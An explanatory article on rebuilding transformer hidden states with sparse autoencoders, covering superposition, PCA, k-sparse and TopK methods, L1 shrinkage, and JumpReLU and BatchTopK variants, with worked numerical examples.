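# Rebuilding transformer hidden states from a few sparse autoencoder directions

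## What does it mean to rebuild a hidden state from a few directions?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to copy its input while using only a few of its many internal units at a time. Since 2023, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the internal states of transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, to find out what those states contain. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break trained networks into parts that a person can understand. Studies report that tens to a few hundred directions, chosen separately for each piece of text from thousands or millions, are enough to rebuild most of an internal state, and that many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing.

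A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and each layer revises the list. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the number of dimensions at hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They also gave the standard account of how the state is computed, in which the model starts with a vector that it looks up for the token and every layer adds its own output to a running sum. This sum is the residual stream, and "hidden state" here usually means its value for one token at one layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

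A direction in this space is a vector of length one. The dot product of a hidden state with a direction gives the amount of the state that lies along that direction. Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, so their dot product is zero.

### Why directions and not neurons

Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every token separately and whose units are the model's neurons. Many neurons respond to more than one thing, so a list that gave each neuron a single label would not fully describe what the model represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one recognisable thing monosemantic.

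Neurons may be more useful than that example suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis for a model's features as sparse autoencoders do. But that result doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no neurons. In an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, which distinguishes neurons from other directions in their space. Layers only add to the residual stream and read from it through matrices. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix to match, would therefore give a model with the same behaviour but entirely different coordinates. So the third number in a hidden state, for example, is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction.

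A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is French". If every feature had a direction orthogonal to all the others, a space of d dimensions would hold at most d features. The superposition hypothesis proposes that networks store more than d features by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this idea in tiny networks. Overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others look slightly present too. Interference is less of a problem when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false signals. When the features in a toy model were common, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each present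 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon.

The residual stream seems crowded in this way. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for real models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training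 therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition.

### The same few directions, or a different few each time

"A few directions" has two meanings, and they lead to different methods.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remainder varies most, and so on. Keeping the first k directions gives an approximation of every hidden state from the same k orthogonal directions. No other fixed set of k directions gives a smaller squared error. This works well when the states all lie near one flat k-dimensional slice of the space. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer compresses data in much the same way.

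A sparse dictionary has many directions, usually more than the space has dimensions, and uses a different few for each token. The motivation is a guess that all the text on the internet involves a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence involves very few. For example, a token in a French recipe and a token in a line of Python may share no directions.

Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, are enough to separate the two methods:

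u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−½, √3/2), u₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose every hidden state is a·u₁, a·u₂ or a·u₃ for some positive number a, with the three directions equally common and the spread of a the same along each. Anyone who has the three directions can write down any state exactly with one coefficient, a, and a note of which direction it multiplies. PCA needs two coefficients, because the mean state is zero and the directions are evenly spaced, so any single line through the origin in their plane captures exactly half of the variance. The three directions are also far from orthogonal, since the cosine between any two is −½. Elhage and colleagues identify this equilateral triangle as the best layout for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions.

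This depends on only one feature being present at a time. If u₁ and u₂ are both present at full strength, their sum is (½, √3/2), which equals −u₃. If all three are present at full strength, the sum is zero, and the state is the same as if none were present.

In real models, choosing directions separately for each token and having more directions to choose from both seem to matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared three ways of using 64 coefficients to rebuild hidden states from nine models, after removing the single direction of greatest variance, which would have dominated the results. In GPT-2, using the same 64 principal components for every token left 54 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. Picking the best 64 components for each token reduced this to 36 per cent. A sparse autoencoder with 64 active units, choosing from four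 times as many directions as the space has dimensions, left 14 per cent. The order was the same in all nine models. The first drop comes entirely from choosing per token, since both methods use the same orthogonal PCA directions. The second drop reflects both a larger set of directions and the training that fitted them, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

### The sparse autoencoder

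As *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, the method assumes that a hidden state is a sparse combination of directions, plus noise, drawn from a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions. The task is to learn the dictionary, and the coefficients for each state, using only a large collection of hidden states.

A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers. Write x for a hidden state with d numbers and M for the number of units, or latents. The encoder turns x into M activations:

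f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are bias vectors, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder builds the approximation x̂ from the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)u₁ + f₂(x)u₂ + … + f_M(x)u_M

Each u is the direction of one latent, and the M directions together are the dictionary. The bias b is a starting point that is the same for every token. Bricken and colleagues used this form on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer, and the same form applies to the residual stream.

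Training adjusts all these numbers to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average. On its own that goal is worthless once M is large. With two latents per coordinate, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, the network can copy every hidden state perfectly and has found out nothing. Such a copy uses about d latents on every token, and it is the sparsity constraint that rules it out. One version of the constraint adds a penalty to the error, so that training minimises

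‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

where a larger λ pushes more activations to zero. The directions must keep length one, or the network could dodge the penalty with long directions and tiny activations. The other common version, the TopK rule, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

In the triangle example, the encoder recovers one active feature exactly but underestimates two that are active together. If the rows of E are u₁, u₂ and u₃ and the biases are zero, the state a·u₁ (with a > 0) gives the dot products a, −a/2 and −a/2. ReLU removes the two negative ones, and the reconstruction is exact. For the state u₁ + u₂ the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the encoder outputs half of each feature and the decoder returns an arrow of half the right length. The dictionary is correct in both cases, and a search over combinations would have found the coefficients 1 and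 1. Such a search takes a great deal of compute for large dictionaries (the exact problem is NP-hard), whereas the encoder needs one matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler encoder partly so that they could train on eight billion samples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the transformer cannot access, since it cannot run such a search either.

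### Counting directions and measuring the rebuild

Two numbers summarise the result. One is the active count, the number of latents that are nonzero on a token, usually averaged over tokens. Papers write it as L0, or as k when the TopK rule fixes it. Delisle and Tan, for example, train with k = 64.

The second number is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖² over all tokens) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖² over all tokens)

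where x̄ is the mean hidden state. The ratio being subtracted is the fraction of variance unexplained. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a model that gives the mean for every token scores 0.

If three tokens have the states u₁, u₂ and u₃, the mean is zero and each state has squared length 1, so the denominator in the variance explained is 3. Training with the penalty above at λ = 0.2 lowers the best activation for each state from 1 to 0.9. Each state then has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, the total is 0.03, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.03/3 = 99 per cent with an active count of 1. If the dictionary lacked u₃, and the network rebuilt the first two states exactly but returned zero for the third, the variance explained would be 67 per cent and the active count two thirds. PCA with one component explains 50 per cent of the variance.

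Subtracting the mean matters. Shifting all three states by (10, 0) raises the sum of their squared lengths from 3 to 303 but leaves the variance at 3. A model that always output (10, 0) would then account for 99 per cent of the squared length and none of the variance.

Definitions differ slightly between papers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of the error, summed over coordinates, by the variance of the states. This leaves out any error that is identical on every token, because a constant error has no variance. A trained bias should absorb most of that error, so the two formulas will usually agree closely.

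### The claim

The claim is that, at a given layer of a transformer, a sparse autoencoder can recover most of the variance of the hidden states from tens to a few hundred directions, chosen for each token from a learned dictionary of thousands to millions. The claim is also that these directions are orthogonal or nearly so, and that each stands for one recognisable thing.

The claim has four parts: the directions are few, they explain most of the variance, they are orthogonal, and each has one meaning. "Few" refers to the number of directions used for each token. The whole dictionary usually has more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, d. "Most of the variance" is measured over a large body of tokens, so the reconstruction can be much worse for single tokens. The directions cannot all be strictly orthogonal if there are more than d of them, so the question is how close to orthogonal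 they are. As a good example of a direction with one meaning, Peng and colleagues reproduce a latent that responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. But this latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and showing that the transformer has a matching feature of its own requires further evidence.

Sparsity, exact reconstruction and orthogonal directions don't always occur together. The triangle is as sparse as possible and its reconstruction is exact, but its directions are far from orthogonal. PCA with all d components is exact and perfectly orthogonal, but it needs every direction for every token. In both cases, the geometry alone doesn't determine whether any of the directions is meaningful.

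## How does a k-sparse autoencoder choose its directions?

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the TopK rule in work on images, as a way to do sparse coding with little computation. Sparse coding is an older method that also describes each input with a few directions from a large dictionary. Most of the k-sparse autoencoder's odd features make sense given how much computation sparse coding takes.

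### Sparse coding and its cost

Sparse coding has roots in neuroscience. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) argued that certain cells in V1, an early visual area of the brain, respond as they do because the brain describes natural images with only a few active cells at a time. Their model treats an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns. To learn the patterns, the algorithm first holds them fixed and finds weights for each image that keep both the error and the total activity low. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the average error over many images, and repeats both steps. Olshausen and Field were especially interested in dictionaries with more patterns than the input has dimensions, where the patterns must overlap.

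The first job is slow because every input needs its own search. Take three directions in a plane and one input:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), w₃ = (−0.8, 0.6), x = (3, 1)

Suppose the code may use two directions. Matching pursuit, a greedy method, takes the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. The dot products of x are 3, 2.6 and −1.8, so it takes 3w₁ and is left with (0, 1). It then takes 0.8w₂, and the remaining squared error is 0.36. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the coefficients after each choice. It arrives at 2.25w₁ + 1.25w₂, which is exactly x. (Any two of these directions could rebuild x exactly, since the plane has only two dimensions. The choice matters when there are thousands of dimensions.)

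The main alternative is an L1 relaxation, which replaces the fixed limit with a λ penalty like the one in the previous section. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes FISTA, a popular solver that repeatedly takes a gradient step on the error and then shrinks every coefficient towards zero. A coefficient that reaches zero can become nonzero again later, so the set of active directions can keep changing until the solver converges.

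Updating the dictionary is slow too. The classic method is K-SVD, which *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes. K-SVD updates the directions one at a time. For each direction, it collects the inputs that use it and subtracts what the other directions contribute to them. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits what is left, and replaces the old direction with that one. The paper reports that earlier implementations had only reached hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples.

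### The algorithm

Makhzani and Frey replaced both jobs with the ordinary training of a small network. The network has tied weights, meaning that the encoder and the decoder use the same vectors. If W is the matrix whose columns are these vectors, one training step goes as follows:

1. Compute an activation for every latent, z = Wᵀx + c.
2. Keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.
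3. Rebuild the input, x̂ = Wz + b, and measure the error ‖x − x̂‖².
4. Pass the gradient of the error back through the k surviving latents only, and adjust their vectors.

The selection in step 2 is the only nonlinear part. Earlier sparse autoencoders usually penalized each latent's average activity over the data, which doesn't guarantee a sparse code for any particular input. The TopK rule limits the number of active latents for every input and has no penalty weight to tune. It also avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, a problem that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions in its history of the method.

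Here is one step with the three directions above, k = 2 and no biases. The activations are 3, 2.6 and −1.8, so the first two latents survive. The reconstruction is

x̂ = 3w₁ + 2.6w₂ = (4.56, 2.08)

and the squared error is 3.60. This is a bad result. With k = 1 the reconstruction would have been (3, 0), with an error of only 1. The trouble is that w₁ and w₂ overlap (their cosine is 0.6), and the network counts the shared part twice.

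The gradient corrects this. Write r = x̂ − x = (1.56, 1.08). The gradient for a surviving vector wᵢ is

2(zᵢr + (r·wᵢ)x)

where the first term comes from the vector's use in the decoder and the second from its use in the encoder. This gives (18.72, 9.60) for w₁, about (18.91, 9.22) for w₂, and zero for w₃. A step of size 0.01 against the gradient moves w₁ to about (0.81, −0.10) and w₂ to about (0.41, 0.71). Running the same input again now gives an error of 0.11. The two vectors are shorter than before and overlap less, with a cosine of 0.40, while w₃ has not moved.

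### Why one pass can stand in for a search

Makhzani and Frey derived their algorithm from iterative thresholding, a family of fast methods for finding sparse codes. Maleki (2009), in *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms*, studied a version that starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← the k largest entries of z + Wᵀ(x − Wz)

with all other entries set to zero. Each round moves the code in the direction that reduces the error and then cuts it back to k entries. Maleki considered such methods much faster than matching pursuit or L1 solvers and better suited to very large problems, although they were weaker than L1 in simulations.

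Iterative thresholding with inversion adds a step. Once the algorithm has chosen a set Γ of k directions, it discards their provisional coefficients and solves for the best ones:

z_Γ = (W_ΓᵀW_Γ)⁻¹W_Γᵀx

where W_Γ contains only the chosen directions. The matrix in front of x is the pseudo-inverse of W_Γ. In the example, this step would turn the coefficients 3 and 2.6 into 2.25 and 1.25 and remove the error completely.

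If z starts at zero, the first round picks the k largest entries of Wᵀx, as the k-sparse encoder does, apart from the bias. The encoder then stops, skipping the inversion, which would take a lot of computation to carry out for every input. Makhzani and Frey argued that a gradient step can replace the inversion, because the pseudo-inverse is the matrix P that minimises ‖x − W_ΓPx‖². Training takes one step towards that minimum and updates the dictionary in the same backward pass.

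The autoencoder changes its directions until their dot products with the input are roughly the right coefficients, instead of solving for the coefficients with the directions fixed. When the chosen directions have length one and meet at right angles, W_ΓᵀW_Γ is the identity matrix, so multiplying by its inverse leaves the dot products unchanged. Makhzani and Frey also proved that a single round selects the correct directions if the overlaps between the dictionary's directions are small enough.

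The one-pass encoder isn't guaranteed to find as good a dictionary as a proper search would, but some evidence suggests that it finds one nearly as good. Valentin and colleagues rewrote K-SVD to run in minutes instead of weeks. They ran it, with matching pursuit as the encoder, on internal states of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose states have 2,304 dimensions. Its results were competitive with those of sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. If the one-pass encoder were a serious handicap, K-SVD should have done much better than the autoencoders. The comparison isn't conclusive, because matching pursuit is also an approximation and both methods could fall short of the best dictionary.

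Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, extended the one-step argument to other sparse autoencoders. They start from sparse coding with a general sparsity penalty, take a single step from zero, and then let training adjust the encoder's weights separately from the dictionary. The choice of penalty determines the activation function:

- An L1 penalty on non-negative coefficients gives a ReLU that first subtracts a constant from every activation.
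- A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients gives JumpReLU, which leaves activations above a threshold unchanged and removes the rest.
- A hard limit of k nonzero coefficients gives TopK.

All three also require the coefficients to be non-negative. Zhu and colleagues see this as a flaw, because a contrast such as male versus female then needs two latents. Their variant keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, and they show a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

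An encoder can also take more steps to choose its directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes a 2025 autoencoder whose encoder runs matching pursuit, choosing one direction at a time. Training passes gradients back through every step. Such an encoder loses some of the speed that motivated the 2013 design.

### What k does to the directions

Makhzani and Frey tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and NORB, a collection of photographs of toys. When a network is trained on images, each direction is also an image, so anyone can look at what the network has learned.

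The pictures depended heavily on k. With a large k, the directions were small local strokes. A smaller k gave longer strokes and more global shapes, and when k was too small, the directions were too global to divide the image into parts. A network that can use many directions at once can build any digit from short generic strokes, but if it can use only a few, each must cover much of the image. The data were the same throughout, so the "parts" that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on how many it can use at once.

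Makhzani and Frey judged the codes by how well a classifier could use them. They report better results on both datasets than with denoising autoencoders, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and restricted Boltzmann machines, another kind of network that learns without labels. On MNIST the k-sparse code had an error rate of 1.35 per cent, against 1.60 per cent for an autoencoder that combined denoising and dropout. They got the best classification results by keeping somewhat more activations than the k used in training. These scores show that the codes were useful for classification, but they don't show whether each direction had a clear meaning.

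A small k caused trouble in training. A latent outside the top k gets no gradient, as happened to w₃ above. A latent that misses the top k on every input is called dead, because it never changes while the latents selected early keep improving. Makhzani and Frey addressed this by lowering k gradually. To reach k = 15, they started at k = 100, so that most latents had learned something before k became small.

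### Sparsity over a batch

*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey's 2015 follow-up, offers a different remedy by applying the limit to each latent instead of each input. Training processes inputs in batches, and each latent keeps only its largest activations across the batch, for example the top 5 per cent. In a batch of 100 digits, every latent is therefore active on about five and learns from them. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, every latent is trained regularly.

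The drawback is that the number of active latents now varies from input to input, with no limit for any single input. BatchTopK, a later rule for language models, also distributes activations across a batch.

The learned pictures changed with the sparsity rate much as they did with k. With 1,000 latents, a rate of 10 per cent (an average of 100 active latents per digit) gave strokes too primitive for good classification, 5 per cent (50 latents) gave longer, more useful strokes, and 2 per cent (20 latents) gave shapes that were too global. A network with 2,000 latents and a 5 per cent rate reached an MNIST error of 1.20 per cent, and stacking a second one lowered this to 1.11 per cent. Both errors are lower than the k-sparse autoencoder's 1.35 per cent, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the batch rule, because the sparsity limit was switched off at test time and the encoder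 could have several layers.

Makhzani and Frey also built a convolutional version, which slides small filters across the image. Without a sparsity rule, convolutional autoencoders learned filters that copied the image, even when dropout removed half of the hidden units. Keeping only the strongest response of each filter in each image prevented this. The resulting features helped most when labels were scarce. With 300 labelled digits, a classifier using these features had an error of 3.47 per cent, compared with 7.18 per cent for a convolutional network trained on the labels alone.

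### From images to words

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors, the lists of numbers that systems such as GloVe and word2vec assign to words. They call their network k-sparse in an older sense of the term, in which there is no TopK rule and a penalty keeps each latent's average activation below a target, here 0.15. The average alone doesn't show whether a code is sparse, because a latent with an average of 0.5 might have an activation of 0.5 on every word. Subramanian and colleagues therefore limited activations to the range from 0 to 1 and added a second penalty, z(1 − z), which is zero only when the activation z is 0 or 1.

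The network turned vectors of 300 numbers into codes with 1,000 latents. To test whether the latents meant anything, Subramanian and colleagues showed people the four words that activated a latent most strongly, mixed with an intruder that activated it weakly. If the four words have something in common, the intruder should stand out. Random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original vectors, an earlier sparse coding method with an L1 penalty, and SPINE.

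| Starting vectors | Original | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

The original coordinates were hardly better than chance, while SPINE's latents were far more coherent. Part of SPINE's lead over sparse coding may come from tuning, because Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgement, but ran sparse coding with its recommended settings.

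Coherence had a mixed effect on other tasks. SPINE's codes did better than the original GloVe vectors on six of seven language tasks, but better than word2vec on only three. Using 2,000 or more latents made the codes easier to interpret but much worse on the tasks.

GloVe and word2vec give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, so the vector's code has to cover all the word's senses. For example, the strongest latents for "remote" included one for rugged, mountainous terrain and, in the word2vec version, another for buttons and passwords. A transformer's hidden state changes with the sentence, so in principle its code needs to cover only the sense used there.

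## How was the method carried over to transformers?

In an early step, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used sparse coding without an autoencoder. Their paper, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied the base version of BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states. Each BERT layer adds to its input and passes on the sum, so they expected a direction from an early layer to persist in later ones and trained one dictionary on the states of all the layers together. For each batch of 200 states, FISTA found non-negative coefficients under an L1 penalty, and a single step then updated the dictionary. Common words such as "the" would have dominated the batches, so the researchers gave them less weight in the update.

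A shared dictionary lets researchers follow a direction from layer to layer. One direction responded to the word "left". At the bottom of the network its strongest activations came from several senses of the word, but by layer 4 they all came from the verb, as in "he left the room". A classifier that used only this direction's activation at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another direction responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations fitted that pattern at layer 6, but 95.5 per cent did at layer 10. These are selected examples, so they show that such directions exist but not how common they are.

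Finding the coefficients was slow. Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 FISTA steps per batch, and 200,000 batches, or 40 million states, took about two days on one graphics card.

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) replaced the search with a one-layer autoencoder and an L1 penalty. Nobody knows the true features of a real transformer, so they built artificial activations from directions they had chosen and checked whether training recovered them. It did, which surprised them because the method was so simple. The method worked poorly at first on activations from a real model, but a brief follow-up on a tiny six-layer language model with 64 neurons in each MLP layer looked more promising.

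### The two papers of 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took the method to the residual stream. They mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose states have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many directions as the state had dimensions, which for the smaller model means 256 to 4,096. Like Makhzani and Frey, they used the same vectors for the encoder and the decoder. This halved the memory required, and it left no doubt about which of two vectors to treat as a latent's direction. A training run used 5 to 50 million states and took less than an hour on one graphics card. (The card was a newer one than Yun and colleagues had, so not all of the speed came from dropping FISTA.)

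The same design did worse on MLP activations. Many latents died. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half were active enough to interpret. More latents stayed active when the encoder and decoder had separate matrices.

Bricken and colleagues worked on an MLP layer from the start. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 neurons, and they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents with separate encoder and decoder matrices. Most of their analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096. They trained on eight billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used, and found that more data made the latents look sharper. They handled dead latents with a technique they called resampling. At intervals during training, they looked for latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs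 that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

Both papers used an L1 penalty, so both teams had to choose its weight λ. Cunningham and colleagues tried a range of values and plotted the number of active directions against the reconstruction error. The curve was smooth, with no bend to mark a natural level of sparsity. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split a state into sparse parts, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments.

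### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

The penalty also distorts the activations that survive it. Suppose a hidden state is a·u, where u is a latent's direction and a is positive. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so the best activation is

f = a − λ/2

or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The correct value is a, but training prefers a smaller one, because near the correct value a small reduction in f saves more in penalty than it costs in error.

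This gives the 0.9 in the first section's example, where a = 1 and λ = 0.2. Weak features lose a larger share of their strength. With the same λ, a feature of strength 0.2 gets an activation of 0.1, half of what it should be, and one of strength 0.1 gets an activation of zero. If 64 latents with orthogonal directions are active at once, each with a true strength of 0.2, the state has a squared length of 64 × 0.04 = 2.56. The squared error is 64 × 0.01 = 0.64, a quarter of the squared length, even though the autoencoder has picked all the right directions.

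A smaller λ would reduce the damage, but it would also let more latents stay on. The penalty both switches latents off and sets the size of the rest, and a single λ controls both effects.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by a team at OpenAI, measured the shrinkage in real autoencoders. The team ran the encoder, kept its choice of latents and the decoder fixed, then solved for the activations that minimised the error. This is much like the inversion step that Makhzani and Frey left out. The best activations were on average larger than the encoder's in ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap in error between the two kinds, so the L1 autoencoders must also have had worse latents or chosen among them less well.

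### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

One remedy, proposed by Wright and Sharkey in 2024, is to multiply each latent's activation by its own correction factor after training. In the one-latent example, this can only be approximate because the L1 penalty subtracts a constant, which no single factor can undo for every activation. A factor of 1/0.9 restores an activation of 0.9 to its correct value of 1, but it raises an activation of 0.1 to only 0.11, when the correct value is 0.2.

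Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the same year, use one part of the encoder to determine which latents are active and another to estimate how large each active latent should be. Training can then push latents to switch off without necessarily lowering the estimates.

JumpReLU autoencoders, from a second 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, instead penalise the number of active latents. In the one-latent example, the loss becomes (a − f)² plus a fixed penalty λ whenever f is above zero. The penalty is the same for any active latent, so the best nonzero activation is exactly a, which gives a loss of λ. Turning the latent off gives a loss of a², so it should be on only when a² is greater than λ. With λ = 0.04, features stronger than 0.2 keep their full strength and weaker ones go to zero. The JumpReLU function applies this cut-off, and training sets a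 separate threshold θ for each latent.

JumpReLU is harder to train because a tiny change in the threshold θ usually changes neither the output nor the number of active latents, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient near the threshold.

The penalty weight must also be found by trial and error. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) needed weights of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to get JumpReLU autoencoders with roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents on GPT-2 Small. For Gemma 2 2B the weights were 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001, so settings that work for one model are of little help with another.

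### TopK at scale

The OpenAI team brought back the TopK rule, which causes no shrinkage and has no penalty weight to tune. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and of a family of models built like GPT-4, including GPT-4 itself. They took the states from three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 family models. The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

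The recipe subtracts the average of each state's coordinates from that state and scales the result to length one before passing it to the autoencoder. Without this step, long states would dominate training, because a state ten times as long contributes a hundred times the squared error for the same relative mistake. The team thought one of the main effects was to reduce the influence of a text's first tokens.

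The other measures deal with dead latents, which become more common as dictionaries grow. An earlier Anthropic autoencoder had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were still alive after training. In the OpenAI team's own tests on GPT-2, up to 90 per cent of latents died when they took no precautions. They counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. (A latent for something even rarer than that would count as dead as well.)

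The first precaution concerns the starting point. The team set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction that it writes. The two matrices can then drift apart, unlike the tied weights of Cunningham and colleagues. A short calculation suggests why this start helps. If only one latent is active, with activation f and direction u, the squared error is

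‖x − f·u‖² = ‖x‖² − 2f(u·x) + f²

The latent reduces the error only if u·x is greater than f/2. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random u is nearly orthogonal to x, so a latent with unrelated encoder and decoder directions usually makes the reconstruction worse when it fires. Training can then reduce the error by silencing it. If the encoder's vector is s·u, with s between 0 and 2, then f = s(u·x) and the latent reduces the error whenever it fires.

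The second precaution is an auxiliary loss. The main reconstruction leaves an error e = x − x̂. The recipe uses the dead latents with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, to build an approximation ê of this error, and adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. The auxiliary loss gives dead latents a gradient, which the main loss does not, and trains them to reconstruct what the living latents do not capture. Resampling had a similar aim but worked by occasional resets, whereas the auxiliary loss acts at every step and adds about 10 per cent to the computation.

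With both precautions, 7 per cent of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead, a little over a million. In tests on GPT-2, most of the improvement came from using the two precautions together. The tests show only that training is using the live latents, not that those latents are good.

TopK also saves computation. Only k latents are nonzero, so the decoder and most of the gradient calculations can skip the rest. The team estimated that this could make training up to six times as efficient. The encoder still has to compute every activation to find the k largest.

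TopK autoencoders become tuned to the k used in training. Keeping slightly more latents after training reduces the error, as Makhzani and Frey had noticed, but keeping many more makes it substantially worse. Training on both k and 4k, with the loss for 4k weighted one eighth as much as the loss for k, prevented this but slightly reduced accuracy at k.

### Sharing the budget over a batch

The OpenAI team also thought that using exactly k latents for every token was probably suboptimal, and suggested limiting the average instead. Bussmann and colleagues did this with BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest activations across a whole batch of n tokens.

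Take two tokens, four latents and k = 2:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Token B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 |

TopK keeps 5 and 4 for token A, and 2 and 0.4 for token B. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4 and 3 for token A and 2 for token B. The average is still two per token, but the 3 has replaced the much smaller 0.4. The 2015 winner-take-all autoencoder gave every latent an equal share of the batch, while BatchTopK sets no quota for tokens or latents.

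If the batch rule were still used after training, a token's code would depend on which other tokens were processed with it. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold. They record the smallest activation kept in each of many batches and average these values. In the example above, with only one batch, the threshold would be 2. After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder is therefore a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents.

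Bussmann and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and on Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 16,384. The autoencoders activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens every text, which holds little information. The reconstructions were better than TopK's at the same average number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure whether the latents were easier to understand, but suggested that they should be about as interpretable as TopK's because the architectures are so similar.

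### Repairs since 2025

Later variants mostly keep this framework, each changing one thing. AbsTopK, described in the previous section, allows negative activations, so one latent can represent both ends of a contrast.

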